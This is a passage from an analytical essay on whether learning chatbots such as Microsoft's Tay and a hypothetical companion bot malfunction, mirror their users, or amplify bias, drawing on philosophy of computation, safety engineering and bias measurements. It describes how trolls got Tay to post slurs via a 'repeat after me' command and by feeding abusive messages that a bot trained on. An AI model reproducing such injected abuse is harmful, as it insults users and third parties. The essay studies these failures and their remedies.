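Both assumptions look less plausible for the companion chatbot, because its users help to make it. The trolls' campaign made it more abusive without anyone changing the code or any hardware failing. De Haas and Houkes could say that the product got worse without a design error. Their opponents would answer that the decision to train on unfiltered messages was the error. This is a good answer here, since the company could have decided otherwise.

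### A function that comes out of training

Buda and colleagues think the usual list of errors needs revising for learned programs. With ordinary software, someone decides what the program should do before anyone writes it. A trained model gets its function from the training data, as if training were an automatic way of finding out what the customer requires. They conclude that the model has no functional specification of its own.

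For that reason they assess a three-part system instead of the model alone. It consists of a training sample (the data), a training engine (the program that does the training), and the resulting learned model. For the companion chatbot, these would be the day's messages, the code that runs every night, and the chatbot that users talk to the next morning. The training engine is ordinary software and has a functional specification, but the learned model doesn't have one.

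Any fault in the sample or the engine, whether an inconsistency or an omission, is a design error for the whole system. The companion chatbot's training would be inconsistent, for example, if it used the penalty −ln *p*, which requires *p* to be between 0 and 1, but the engineers let the model output any positive number. The model might then give 3 as the probability of abuse, and the penalty for a civil message would be −ln(1 − 3), which is undefined. An omission could be a forgotten setting, such as how many examples the engine should process before each adjustment.

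The learned model can make two further kinds of error. The first, an error of prediction, is a wrong answer. No model can avoid these entirely, because it learns an approximation from limited examples and the outcomes also depend on things that the data don't record. Some are very strange. When researchers changed a picture of a panda in ways that people could not see, a model that normally performed well classified it as a gibbon with high confidence.

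An error of justification is a right answer reached for a bad reason. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to tell wolves from dogs, using photographs in which the wolves often stood in snow. The model learned to classify the animals by the background. Buda and colleagues count this as an error even when the model's answers are correct.

They don't discuss a chatbot like the companion, but one can sort its faults this way. An abusive reply isn't an error of prediction, because the model correctly estimates that 1% of users' messages are abusive. The category of justification is more useful. It covers the chatbot that trained only on polite conversations and learned to match the other person's tone, whose fault was hard to explain on the specification view. That chatbot is polite for a bad reason from its first day, before any rude user writes to it.

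A learned model lacks a functional specification only in the sense that no programmer turned a requirement into instructions, so nobody can check the model by comparing the two line by line. The company can still write down "at most one abusive reply in a thousand" and test each morning's model against it before users see it. This requirement doesn't come out of training, and the model can violate it. Guide dogs also get their skills from training, and the schools still fail some of them.

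The objective can't replace such a requirement, because it may not settle individual cases. Models that do equally well on a test can contradict each other on particular examples, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. One version of the chatbot might assign slightly too high a probability to abuse in conversations about football and slightly too low a probability in conversations about music, while another does the reverse. If the two topics are equally common and attract equal abuse, both versions have the same average penalty. The objective then doesn't determine whether an extra insult about football departs from the design.

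### Correctness as agreement among users

Buda and colleagues propose that no single specification should be treated as the authority. In their user-level theory, a program's users are all those who make demands on it, including its designers, programmers, owners, policymakers, the public, and even other programs that interact with it. The specification collects these demands, and the program is correct when they all converge.

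This allows the standard to change after release. In 2000 a retired man named Tatsuo Horiuchi took up painting and, to save money, used the drawing tools in Excel, Microsoft's spreadsheet program. Nobody had designed Excel for this, but the technique became popular and Excel's developers eventually released better drawing tools. The same year, a student in Manila used macros, small programs that run in Microsoft software, to write the ILOVEYOU virus, which reached about a tenth of the computers on the internet. Microsoft responded by blocking macros in downloaded files by default. Buda and colleagues call an unforeseen use a miscomputation only if the specification explicitly forbids it, whereas a theory that called every unforeseen use incorrect would put Horiuchi's painting and the virus in the same class.

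They do not apply their theory to Tay, but it can be applied. A few users first tried getting Tay to repeat slurs, the trick spread after the post on 4chan, and Microsoft rejected it by taking Tay offline. Outsiders don't know whether any Microsoft document had forbidden it before the launch. If none had, the tweets were not miscomputations by this rule, although identical tweets a week later would have been. That is hard to accept when one thinks of the people the tweets insulted, but companies often treat their products similarly, calling a loophole a bug only once they have decided to close it.

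Where the fault lay depends on which part of Tay produced the tweet. If Tay trained on the trolls' messages, the training sample was bad, which is a design error. If a programmer wrote the "repeat after me" command, the command was ordinary software with its own functional specification, which it probably met.

Buda and colleagues add two kinds of miscomputation for learning systems. An implementation miscomputation occurs when some part of the system carries out the designers' intentions badly. An instruction miscomputation occurs when the output conflicts with what the user asked for. They found both in Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which they tested between August 2024 and May 2025. When they asked for a person holding a fork, they got realistic pictures of varied people, but asking for a person holding a knife produced male cartoon characters, all with wooden spoons. Adding "in the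 kitchen" brought back realistic people with knives. They suspect that automatic measures against violent or biased pictures caused this.

Tay's abusive tweets were implementation miscomputations because Microsoft did not want them, but they were not instruction miscomputations, because the trolls did want them. Refusing to repeat a slur would have been an instruction miscomputation but not an implementation one. So as long as the trolls count as users, no reply to them could have been fully correct. Somebody has to decide whose demands to leave out, and Buda and colleagues offer no rule for doing so. If a designer already knows that trolls don't count, the theory adds little to the judgment that Tay went wrong.

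### Kripke's paradox and the function of a machine

Manganini gives a more radical reason for turning to users. It comes from a paradox that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein's writing on rules. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. All of those sums fit addition, but they also fit an invented operation called quaddition:

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

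This person answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. That is right if "+" meant addition all along, but if it meant quaddition, the answer should have been 5. The person's past sums fit both. Explaining "+" in other words only raises the same question about those words. Kripke's sceptic argues that no mental image, habit or other fact about the person settles the question either, and concludes that there is no fact about which operation the person meant.

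Manganini applies this to machines. On the usual view, a designer's intention fixes a program's function, and the designer writes that intention down as a functional specification. Suppose the rule for the traffic lights at a crossroads is that the north light or the east light must be red at all times. The word "Red" in this rule is a symbol, and it stands for red only if the designer meant it to. If no fact determines what the designer meant, none determines which function the traffic lights perform.

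Watching the machine won't help, because it produces a limited number of outputs before it wears out, and any of them might be due to a breakdown. The program with the mistyped plus sign gives 4 for 2 and 2, just as a multiplication program would. Another test would expose that mistake, but no series of tests covers every input. One also can't call an output a breakdown without already knowing what the machine should have done. Kripke pointed out that a programmer might even have meant to make use of wires that melt.

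A chatbot that copies its users could pose the same puzzle, though Manganini doesn't discuss one. If the companion chatbot's first 10,000 conversations are all polite, "copy your users" and "converse pleasantly" call for the same replies, just as addition and quaddition give the same answers for numbers below 57. The two rules call for different replies once a user is rude. The company may produce a document that says "be a good friend", but that doesn't settle which reply is correct, because good friends sometimes trade insults. A second document explaining the first would need interpreting too.

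If neither description is uniquely the chatbot's function, then no fact makes its first insult an error or a success. The technical view, that it malfunctioned, and the specification view, that it did its job, would both be unsupported, because both assume that there is a definite design to compare the behaviour with. The abuse would still be real, and the company would still have the same reasons to stop it.

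There are reasons not to go this far. Manganini assumes Kripke's premise without arguing for it, and other philosophers have disputed it at length. The paradox also applies as much to a pocket calculator as to a chatbot, so it gives no special reason to doubt that learned programs have functions. Anyone who accepts that a calculator is for arithmetic can equally say that a chatbot is for pleasant conversation, if that is what its makers set out to build.

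A more ordinary problem with learned programs is that their training data may fit several functions, as in CoinRun. Designers can often solve it by adding data. Manganini draws a related contrast with the philosopher Hurshman, who argues that designers understand many machine-learning systems too poorly for their intentions to give those systems functions. Better methods of inspecting models might answer Hurshman's objection, but they would not answer Manganini's, because the paradox is about whether there is a fact to discover.

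### Manganini's pragmatic answer

Manganini still allows people to say what machines are for. Kripke proposed that a community may say Jones means addition by "+" if his answers agree with the community's often enough, whether or not a mental fact lies behind them. Manganini treats the user-level theory as the equivalent for machines. The purposes of designers and users still matter, but their agreement in practice replaces the meaning of the specification as the basis for saying what a machine is for.

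The traffic light example shows how this might happen. A small hardware fault keeps one light red for a few seconds too long, so that both lights are red at once. Some pedestrians notice and use the gap to cross, and others copy them. The designers, who had thought only of vehicles, see a glitch, but the pedestrians see a working crossing, so for now the two groups give the same machine different functions. If the designers later write the gap into the specification, it becomes part of what the lights are for. The original rule never forbade the gap, since at least one light was always red.

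On this account, an insult from the companion chatbot is an error if the company and its customers treat pleasant conversation as the chatbot's purpose. They would show this by complaining about insults, apologising for them and correcting them. No further fact about the training code is needed. When the parties disagree, as Microsoft and the trolls did about Tay, the function remains in dispute until one side gives way or the owner switches the system off, as Microsoft did.

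An agreement among users can leave out the people a chatbot talks about. Tay, for example, insulted a game developer, and a person can be the target of a tweet without having used the bot that wrote it. If a company and its customers were content with a chatbot that abused outsiders, the abuse would count as correct performance. Policymakers also count as users under the theory and can make demands on outsiders' behalf, but that protects outsiders only if a policymaker takes up their case.

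## The view that the system worked and the fault lies outside it

After Tay's first day, some people on Twitter argued that nothing had gone wrong with it. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) analysed 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found that one of the two main reactions was to treat Tay as a victim of bad people. One user asked why Microsoft should apologise for a bot that "just held up a mirror" to what people find funny. Another called Tay a success because it had become exactly like an internet troll.

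On this view, the program worked correctly even when it produced abuse, just as a thermometer works correctly when it shows a low temperature in cold weather. The fault must therefore lie elsewhere. Some people blame the society that produced the data. Others blame the decision to release the program where it could do harm, which usually means blaming the company.

### Associations in ordinary text

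The best evidence that a learning system can copy society accurately comes from an experiment on word associations. Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure people's associations by timing how quickly people pair concepts. People pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant words much faster than the other way round.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, looked for the same associations in a program that had only text to learn from. The program, GloVe, represents each word by 300 numbers, which it calculates from the words that tend to appear nearby. Caliskan and colleagues used a version trained on 840 billion tokens from the web. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar numbers, and a quantity called the cosine measures how similar they are. To find out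 how pleasant a word *w* is, they calculated

*s*(*w*) = average cosine of *w* with pleasant words − average cosine of *w* with unpleasant words.

If "rose" averages 0.30 with the pleasant words and 0.10 with the unpleasant ones, its score is 0.20. If "wasp" averages 0.12 and 0.22, its score is −0.10. The effect size is the average score of the flowers minus the average score of the insects, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. With equal numbers of flowers and insects, it can't be more than 2.

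The effect size for flowers and insects was 1.50, and the original psychological experiment found 1.35 in 32 people. The program also associated European American names with pleasant words more strongly than it did African American names. The effect size was 1.41, against 1.17 in people. Caliskan and colleagues caution that the two sets of effect sizes aren't directly comparable, because one comes from words and the other from people. But every human association they tested also appeared in the program.

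They then measured how strongly the program associated the names of 50 occupations with women, and compared this with the percentage of US workers in each occupation in 2015 who were women. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

These results have limits. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticizes such studies for usually relying on short word lists and often having no neutral words for comparison. The test of whether male names go with careers and female names with family, for example, used only eight names of each kind. A correlation of 0.90 also doesn't measure the strength of the associations, since it would be the same if the program had doubled every one of them. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that copying alone doesn't explain which biases language models show.

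Even a perfect copy of the text may be a poor description of the world. The figures on occupations match who does which job, but the figures on names match an attitude. Bryson (2017) recalls being told that the study had "proved prejudices are true", and answers that people associate "good" with their right hand much more easily than with their left. This association survives as a cultural habit, although for centuries hardly anyone in Europe has believed that the left side of the body is bad. Likewise, when Tay insulted a game developer, the insult may have been a fair sample of how some Twitter users wrote about that person, but that didn't make it accurate.

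### Bias that perfect data would keep

To blame society, one must show that the unwanted pattern came from society and not from how somebody built or used the program. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined a biased computer system as one that systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people, and they divided such bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that existed before the system. Technical bias comes from technical limits or choices, as when a booking screen has room for only a few flights and travel agents ignore the rest. Emergent bias appears after release, when the users or their society differ from what the designers had assumed. For example, a cash machine with written instructions disadvantages people in a neighbourhood where many can't read.

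A companion chatbot that learned insults from its users has a preexisting bias, so it fits the mirror view. But if the company had trained it on polite conversations and then released it to a much ruder public, the bias would be emergent, and the fault would lie in the company's assumptions about its users.

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses "historical bias" to mean a problem that remains even with perfect sampling and measurement. Its example is an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, so results with 5% women would have been accurate. Google still changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. Suresh and Guttag think the people affected, among others, should judge what harm the accurate figure might do, because that can't be determined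 from the data.

Suresh and Guttag also describe an invented case of what they call measurement bias, which is easy to mistake for historical bias. An engineer finds that a program for detecting smiles misses more of them on women's faces, and fixes much of the problem by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague tries the same fix on a program that seldom rates female job candidates as suitable, but nothing changes. The colleague had trained the program on people's ratings of candidates, which may have been prejudiced, instead of on how qualified the candidates were, so its low ratings don't show that the women were less qualified. Amazon's recruiting tool, which learned from past hiring, arguably had the same flaw.

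Historical bias is therefore the only one of these cases in which the data are right and the world is at fault. Even so, Suresh and Guttag define it as a misalignment between the world as it is and the values or objectives that a model should encode. An alignment researcher would call this gap between the ideal specification and the data a specification failure. The two descriptions are compatible because society can be to blame for the pattern and the company for copying it, just as a newspaper is responsible for printing a slander even if someone else said it first.

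The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whose book *The AI Mirror* (2024) made the metaphor well known, doesn't use it as an excuse either. Vallor argues that AI systems reflect human thought without thinking, and that they reflect the past, mainly the part that people recorded. So anyone who lets such a system guide decisions is likely to repeat old patterns.

### Harm without a broken part

The other defence of the program is that it was sound but its makers put it in the wrong place. Engineers who study accidents have a well-developed theory of how sound parts can cause harm. Its best-known author, Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) explains that, in this theory, accidents result from inadequate control over behaviour that affects safety, with or without a broken component. *System Safety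 and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists as the first of Leveson's lessons that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that interactions between components can cause an accident even when each component follows its specification.

Suppose the companion chatbot's company instructs a team to read complaints every Friday. Trolls start a campaign on Monday. The storage program saves their messages correctly, the training program fits the model to them each night, and the server sends the model's replies. By Friday, the chatbot has been insulting people for four days, even though every component met its specification and every employee followed instructions.

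Leveson calls a system state a hazard if it would lead to a loss under the worst environmental conditions. Here the loss is that somebody gets insulted, the worst conditions are a troll campaign, and the hazard is that the chatbot sends replies based on messages nobody has checked. The company can't prevent troll campaigns, but it can remove the hazard by checking each day's messages before training on them.

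This theory only partly supports the defender, because Leveson's approach counts a product's management and operation as parts of the system. It supports the claim that the chatbot's program worked, but it also implies that the larger system, which includes the company, lacked a control it needed.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, apply a similar argument to Tay. They define learning software as software that changes its program in response to its interactions, and think it always has the kind of vulnerability Microsoft blamed. They argue that Microsoft may not have foreseen this particular attack, but should have known that Tay might do something unforeseen, and that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse".

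They also propose a remedy that Microsoft could have used in 2016. If employees had monitored Tay's output closely enough during its first 24 hours, none of the offensive tweets would have reached the public, and the trolls couldn't have told whether their messages were having any effect. Neff and Nagy count about 93,000 tweets, slightly fewer than IEEE Spectrum did. Over 16 hours, that is about 97 a minute. If checking a tweet takes five seconds, one person can check 12 a minute, so Microsoft could easily have afforded the eight or nine people at a time needed to read everything before it appeared.

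Miller and colleagues ask developers of learning software that deals with the public to control the environment in which it first learns, and to test it for longer and with more safeguards than ordinary programs. They also want developers to be open about what they don't know about the software and to accept stronger regulation, including review boards like those that approve university experiments on people.

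The rule about ignorance seems too strict as a measure of blame, because it would apply equally to a company that tested its chatbot for a year and to one that never tested it. It works better as a rule about who has to answer for the result. In earlier work, Miller and colleagues assigned some responsibility to everyone who buys, trains or deploys such software, which would include the trolls who set out to corrupt Tay.

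Blaming deployment can also be hard to distinguish from blaming the specification. When Microsoft released a bot that was supposed to learn on Twitter, it was also choosing Twitter's users as a source of data, and the data are part of the specification. The two are easier to distinguish when a program doesn't learn after its release. Suresh and Guttag mention programs that give judges a risk score for defendants. A score may be exactly what the program's designers intended, but a judge may interpret it in a way they never expected. Suresh and Guttag call this deployment bias.

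### Sharing the blame with users

Neff and Nagy propose that Tay showed "symbiotic agency", meaning that people and the program acted through each other. Tay couldn't have written its tweets without users to prompt it, and the users needed Tay to get their slogans published under a Microsoft account. Neff and Nagy therefore reject both popular accounts of Tay, that immoral users corrupted a neutral tool and that a technology got out of control. People's ideas of what a chatbot is for also affected what they did with it. Microsoft had meant Tay to be fun for young people, while many users saw it as an objective picture of humanity, a view Neff and Nagy say the technology didn't justify.

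This plausibly describes how the tweets came about, but it leaves open who should have prevented them. Two people can both be necessary for a result without being equally to blame. *Tay is you* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) argues that responsibility requires agency and rationality, and so can't be assigned directly to a bot.

Some bot makers also deny responsibility for their bots. Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, describes a talk in which the Twitter bot maker Tony Veale insisted that anyone who held him responsible for his bots didn't understand agency. Bryson disagreed, and thought more highly of Microsoft, which in Bryson's view should have known better but had taken responsibility for its mistake. The designer Caroline Sinders, whom Neff and Nagy quote, was harsher, writing that if people can teach a bot to be racist, "that's a design flaw".

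### XiaoIce as a comparison

If the environment was at fault, a similar bot should behave well in a different one. Microsoft's XiaoIce, launched in China in May 2014, allows that comparison because Tay used the same technology. Peter Lee wrote in the apology for Tay, quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*, that XiaoIce was delighting some 40 million users. Neff and Nagy conclude that the code "became a racist sociopath" when Microsoft exposed it to American users but was by all accounts better behaved on Chinese networks.

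The number of XiaoIce users is uncertain. Fortune (2016) reported that it had 40 million followers on the social network Weibo but chatted with only 15 million of them, and Neff and Nagy give 20 million registered users. All these figures are far larger than Tay's audience, and XiaoIce had been running for almost two years by then. That record is some evidence that the technology didn't have to produce abuse.

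It is weaker evidence that the users made the difference, because much else differed too:

| | XiaoIce | Tay |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | A censored web, where authorities and platforms remove forbidden messages | Twitter, which had a known harassment problem |
| Visibility | Less public networks | Public tweets that anyone could screenshot |
| Persona | Based on users who didn't swear or bully | Based on the chatter of American teenagers |
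| Filters | On a range of topics | Apparently none for slurs |

Moderation is part of the environment, so it supports the defender's case up to a point. Santa Clara University quotes the journalist Peter Bright, who suggested that Chinese censorship, and the restraint it causes in users, may well have protected XiaoIce. If so, XiaoIce's record doesn't show that Chinese users were kinder, only that someone else was doing the filtering. Visibility also affects the evidence, because an insult in a private chat is less likely to reach a journalist than one on Twitter.

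Microsoft designed the persona and the filters itself. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that the company collected the conversations of millions of people and labelled each person's persona as desirable or not, based partly on whether their conversations contained swearing or bullying. Most of the desirable users were young women, so Microsoft gave XiaoIce the persona of a sympathetic 18-year-old girl. It also tuned XiaoIce for the number of turns in a conversation, averaged over months so that tricks that only prolong one chat wouldn't raise the score. The paper describes the system as of 2018, and the 2016 version may have differed.

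Microsoft confirmed the filters in November 2016 but wouldn't say which topics they covered. Lui (2016), in *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*, reports that XiaoIce gave evasive answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre and even about Donald Trump. Evasion also helped against at least one troll. According to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft's Chinese AI bot knows how to deal with racist comments*, a user sent XiaoIce a photograph of Hitler, asked whether the man was handsome, and got the reply "I'm fine." This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that design affected the bot's behaviour, because the environment was hostile and the bot still didn't say anything racist.

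The companion chatbot shows why such a comparison can't establish who is at fault. Suppose the company releases it in two countries where 1% of what people write is abusive. In one, the platform deletes 95% of the abusive messages before they reach the chatbot, so abuse makes up 0.0005/0.9905, or about 0.05%, of what the chatbot learns from. In the other, nobody deletes anything and the rate stays at 1%. The environment clearly made the difference, but the company could have got the same 0.05% in the second country by installing the same filter itself. Either change would have prevented most of the abuse, and the comparison doesn't show who should have made one.

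A fairer test of the environment's effect would run one bot with the same data, persona and filters on both platforms, and count the offensive replies in a random sample from each. Neff and Nagy describe the two programs as the same code, but they studied how people reacted to Tay and say they didn't set out to explain its inner workings.

### Describing abuse and committing it

The comparison with a thermometer fails in one respect, because a thermometer only measures. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words, but they serve different purposes. If the man's purchases don't match the detective's list, the detective should correct the list, but if they don't match the man's own list, the mistake is in what he bought.

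The companion chatbot's learned probabilities accurately describe what its users write. About 1% of their messages are abusive, and a moderator might find that useful to know. The company then used the same probabilities to choose what the chatbot says, and for that purpose they were wrong from the start. When the chatbot insults users, they don't learn how common abuse is.

A program that records how rarely a company has hired women is useful to a historian or a court. If the company uses the same program to choose whom to interview, the old pattern continues. Arvind Narayanan worried, in a statement published by the University of Bath, that AI systems may be perpetuating patterns of bias that "we might be trying to move away from".

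A defender can reply that the fault here is in how the program is used, not in the program itself. That seems right about word associations. Caliskan and colleagues suggest using their test to study the attitudes of people who are no longer alive to answer questions, and removing the prejudice from the program would make it useless for that purpose. The reply is less convincing about the companion chatbot, because its makers built it to talk to its users and it never only described them.

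Its makers also chose what it would copy. Bryson gives the example of a phone keyboard that learns from what people write to suggest the next word. It never helps to finish certain words, because suggesting them by mistake would be socially unacceptable. Caliskan and colleagues similarly recommend that developers let programs learn from language and then add explicit rules about acceptable behaviour. Once such rules are practical, leaving them out is also a design decision. XiaoIce's evasions about Tiananmen show that the people who write the rules may leave out things that users ought to hear. That is a reason to argue about the rules, but it doesn't make an unfiltered copy neutral.

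Finally, someone who says that a system worked has to show that it did. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complain that even critics of AI tend to assume that deployed systems work. They examined 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology's failure reportedly caused harm. In one, Idaho set limits on disabled people's Medicaid assistance with a formula based on past records, after discarding two-thirds of the records because of errors and nonsensical data. Someone who assumed that the formula worked might have blamed the cuts on the state's harsh policies, when much of the trouble was bad data. Raji and colleagues say that people who fear misspecified objectives also assume too much, namely that engineers can get a system to carry out whatever objective they give it.

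Raji and colleagues also blame the system for some failures that the defender would blame on users. These include missing safety features, failure under deliberate attack, and failure when people use a system in ways its designers hadn't planned for. In one year, Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches, which made false matches much more likely. Raji and colleagues point out that the designers could have built in warnings or error messages, and conclude that a system without them doesn't function properly.

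This standard is broad, and Raji and colleagues admit that functionality is hard to define. But their demand for evidence is reasonable, and only some cases meet it. The companion chatbot's predictions are accurate by assumption, and Caliskan and colleagues found that GloVe's associations match the labour statistics. Nobody outside Microsoft has compared Tay's tweets with the messages it received, so the people who called it a mirror were guessing.

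## Whether such systems copy their environment or exaggerate it

Most of the views so far assume that the system only mirrors its environment, so that if 1% of users' messages are abusive, 1% of its replies are too. A chatbot that learned from the same messages but was abusive in 5% of its replies would exaggerate the pattern, which researchers call amplification. They usually measure it with gender and occupations, because governments publish the real figures.

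*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that language models don't merely mirror their data. It cites studies in which models exaggerated human biases, and others in which models had biases that the data probably didn't contain, such as a preference for text written by language models. Recent measurements support part of this, but not all of the results show exaggeration.

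### Language models in 2025 and 2026

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, had four language models write more than 1.5 million profiles of imaginary American workers in 41 occupations, and compared them with US labour statistics. A model that followed the statistics would make about 23% of its chefs women. Most of the models instead gave nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender. In the median occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium did this for every profile, GPT-4 for 99% of them and Gemini 2.5 for 89%.

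They also measured the entropy of gender within each occupation in bits, where an even split scores 1. The real workforce averaged 0.66, about the same as a split of 83 to 17. The models averaged between 0.15 and 0.45, and the lowest of these is close to the 0.14 that a split of 98 to 2 scores.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model favoured the gender that is in the minority in reality. In 20 of those, it made women the majority in a male-dominated occupation. All four models made most chefs women. Women are 20% of American software developers but were 85% of those Gemini produced. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that measures meant to increase diversity overcorrected. They therefore distinguish a shift, which raises or lowers a group's share across occupations, from exaggeration, which increases an occupation's existing imbalance.

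However, this comparison uses labour statistics, not training data, so it can't show whether the models copied their data. Testing that requires a model with public training data, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched OLMo's training text for 220 occupations and found only 28 that appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Women were rarer in this text than in the workforce, and slightly rarer still in the original model's output. Further training on instructions increased the share of women in the output, but stereotypes about particular jobs remained. The comparison between text and output is rough, because a "he" in the same sentence as "nurse" may refer to the patient.

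Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested a newer model, OLMo 3, at each stage of its training. They asked it for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender, and estimated the odds that the story was about a woman (the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man). Compared with the original model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after training on example conversations, 2.77 times as high after training on people's or programs' preferences, and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If the original model had written about women half the time, a factor of 3.14 would raise that to 76%.

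The example conversations don't seem to explain the first increase. Female words were only 7.7% more common in them than male words, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. The model moved away from this skew toward men in the occupations, so it neither copied nor exaggerated it. But counting words across a whole dataset may miss patterns such as a concentration of women in the stories. The ranking of occupations persisted, with carpenters far less likely to be women than secretaries at every stage.

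### Always choosing the likeliest answer

The earlier proof that the best predictor is a copy concerns the probabilities a model learns. Somebody must still choose how to turn those probabilities into answers, and that choice can exaggerate a pattern even if the model learned perfectly.

Suppose 67% of the people cooking in a set of photographs are women, and a program must state the cook's gender in photographs too blurred to show it. If it says "woman" 67% of the time and "man" 33% of the time, it is right in about 56% of cases (0.67² + 0.33²). If it always says "woman", it is right in 67%. A designer who rewards accuracy therefore rewards the program for exaggerating a 67 to 33 split into 100 to 0.

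Most photographs contain some evidence of the person's gender, so the exaggeration is usually partial. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a program to recognise activities and the people doing them. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training images but 16% of the cooks the program identified in new ones. Guessing "woman" whenever a photograph was unclear could produce a change of that size. If half the photographs were clear, the program would label 0.5 × 67% + 50%, or 83.5%, of the cooks as women and 16.5% as men.

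Amplification averaged 5 percentage points across 212 activities, and 7.2 points across those in which one gender made up more than 70% of the training images. Men were 87.8% of the people tuning something in the training images and all of those in the program's predictions. But fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. Zhao and colleagues then pushed the program's overall gender ratios towards those in the training data, which cut the amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy.

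The temperature setting in chatbots, *T*, has a similar effect. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a temperature of 0.5 turns a 67 to 33 split into about 80 to 20, and as *T* approaches zero the split approaches 100 to 0.

The same setting makes rare outputs rarer. If one reply in a hundred is abusive at a temperature of 1, the formula gives about one in ten thousand at 0.5. This calculation is simplified, because a chatbot applies the temperature to each word, not to whole replies. So this cause of amplification can explain why nearly every imaginary nurse is a woman, but it can't easily explain why a chatbot would be more abusive than its users.

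### Training on rewards

Training a model on rewards can narrow its answers before anyone sets a temperature. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, wrote 4,442 prompts that ask for an arbitrary choice, such as a random popular butterfly, and put each one to a model 30 times. One version of OLMo 3 chose the monarch every time. They counted a prompt as biased if a single answer made up more than 65% of the 30:

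| Stage of OLMo 3 | Prompts with one dominant answer |
|---|---|
| Original model, trained to predict text | 17.8% |
| After training on example conversations | 35.8% |
| After training on preferences | 46.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51.5% |

The figure was 54.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 77.7% for Anthropic's Sonnet-5. Vo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 throughout, so temperature alone can't explain the rise from stage to stage.

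Most of the added narrowness depended on the prompt's wording. OLMo 3 answered 42 in 73% of responses when asked directly for a random number, but in only 13% when asked in everyday situations, such as filling in a raffle ticket. The share of prompts with a dominant answer that survived such rewording rose much less over the four stages, from 9.8% to 12.6%.

The mathematics of a common kind of reward training shows why it can narrow a model's answers. The objective is the average reward minus a penalty, β times the new model's divergence from the original one. If the original model gives answer *x* the probability *p*(*x*), and *x* earns the reward *r*(*x*), the best new probability is proportional to

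*p*(*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*)/β).

Suppose the original model uses one greeting 67% of the time and another 33%. If the more common one earns 1 more point of reward and β is 0.5, its odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its share becomes 94%. If both earn the same reward, the split stays at 67 to 33. A mild preference among the raters is therefore enough to remove most of the variety, even though no rater wanted every conversation to begin the same way. Vo and colleagues found results that fit this explanation, but they didn't test it.

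### Image generators and mismatched captions

Image generators usually do worse than language models in these comparisons. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, with 100 images per occupation. Women's share of the images was lower than their share of the US workforce by an average of 27.1 percentage points in version 1.5, 27.6 in 2.1, 31.2 in SDXL and 20.4 in 3 Medium. The gap may depend on the type of job. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) tested 13 models on 75 professions and found that the images exaggerated the share of men in stereotypically male jobs but roughly matched the statistics in stereotypically female ones.

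Both comparisons use labour statistics, so the gap could have come from the images on which the generators trained. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion with its own training images for 62 occupations. If *T* is the percentage of women in the training images for an occupation, and *G* the percentage in the generated ones, they define amplification as

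|*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|.

For engineers, *T* was 25 and *G* was 10, so the amplification was 40 − 25, or 15 points. The average over all occupations was 12.57 points.

Most of this apparent exaggeration came from comparing prompts that don't mention gender with training captions that often do. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated the gender, against 30% for male mechanics. The prompt "a photo of the face of an engineer" states no gender, so the images it generates should be compared with training images whose captions don't state it either. Women made up 10% of the engineers in those training images, the same share as in the generated images.

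Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were more and more like the prompts:

| Training captions in the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Those most similar, without gender words | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves, reused as prompts | 0.68 |

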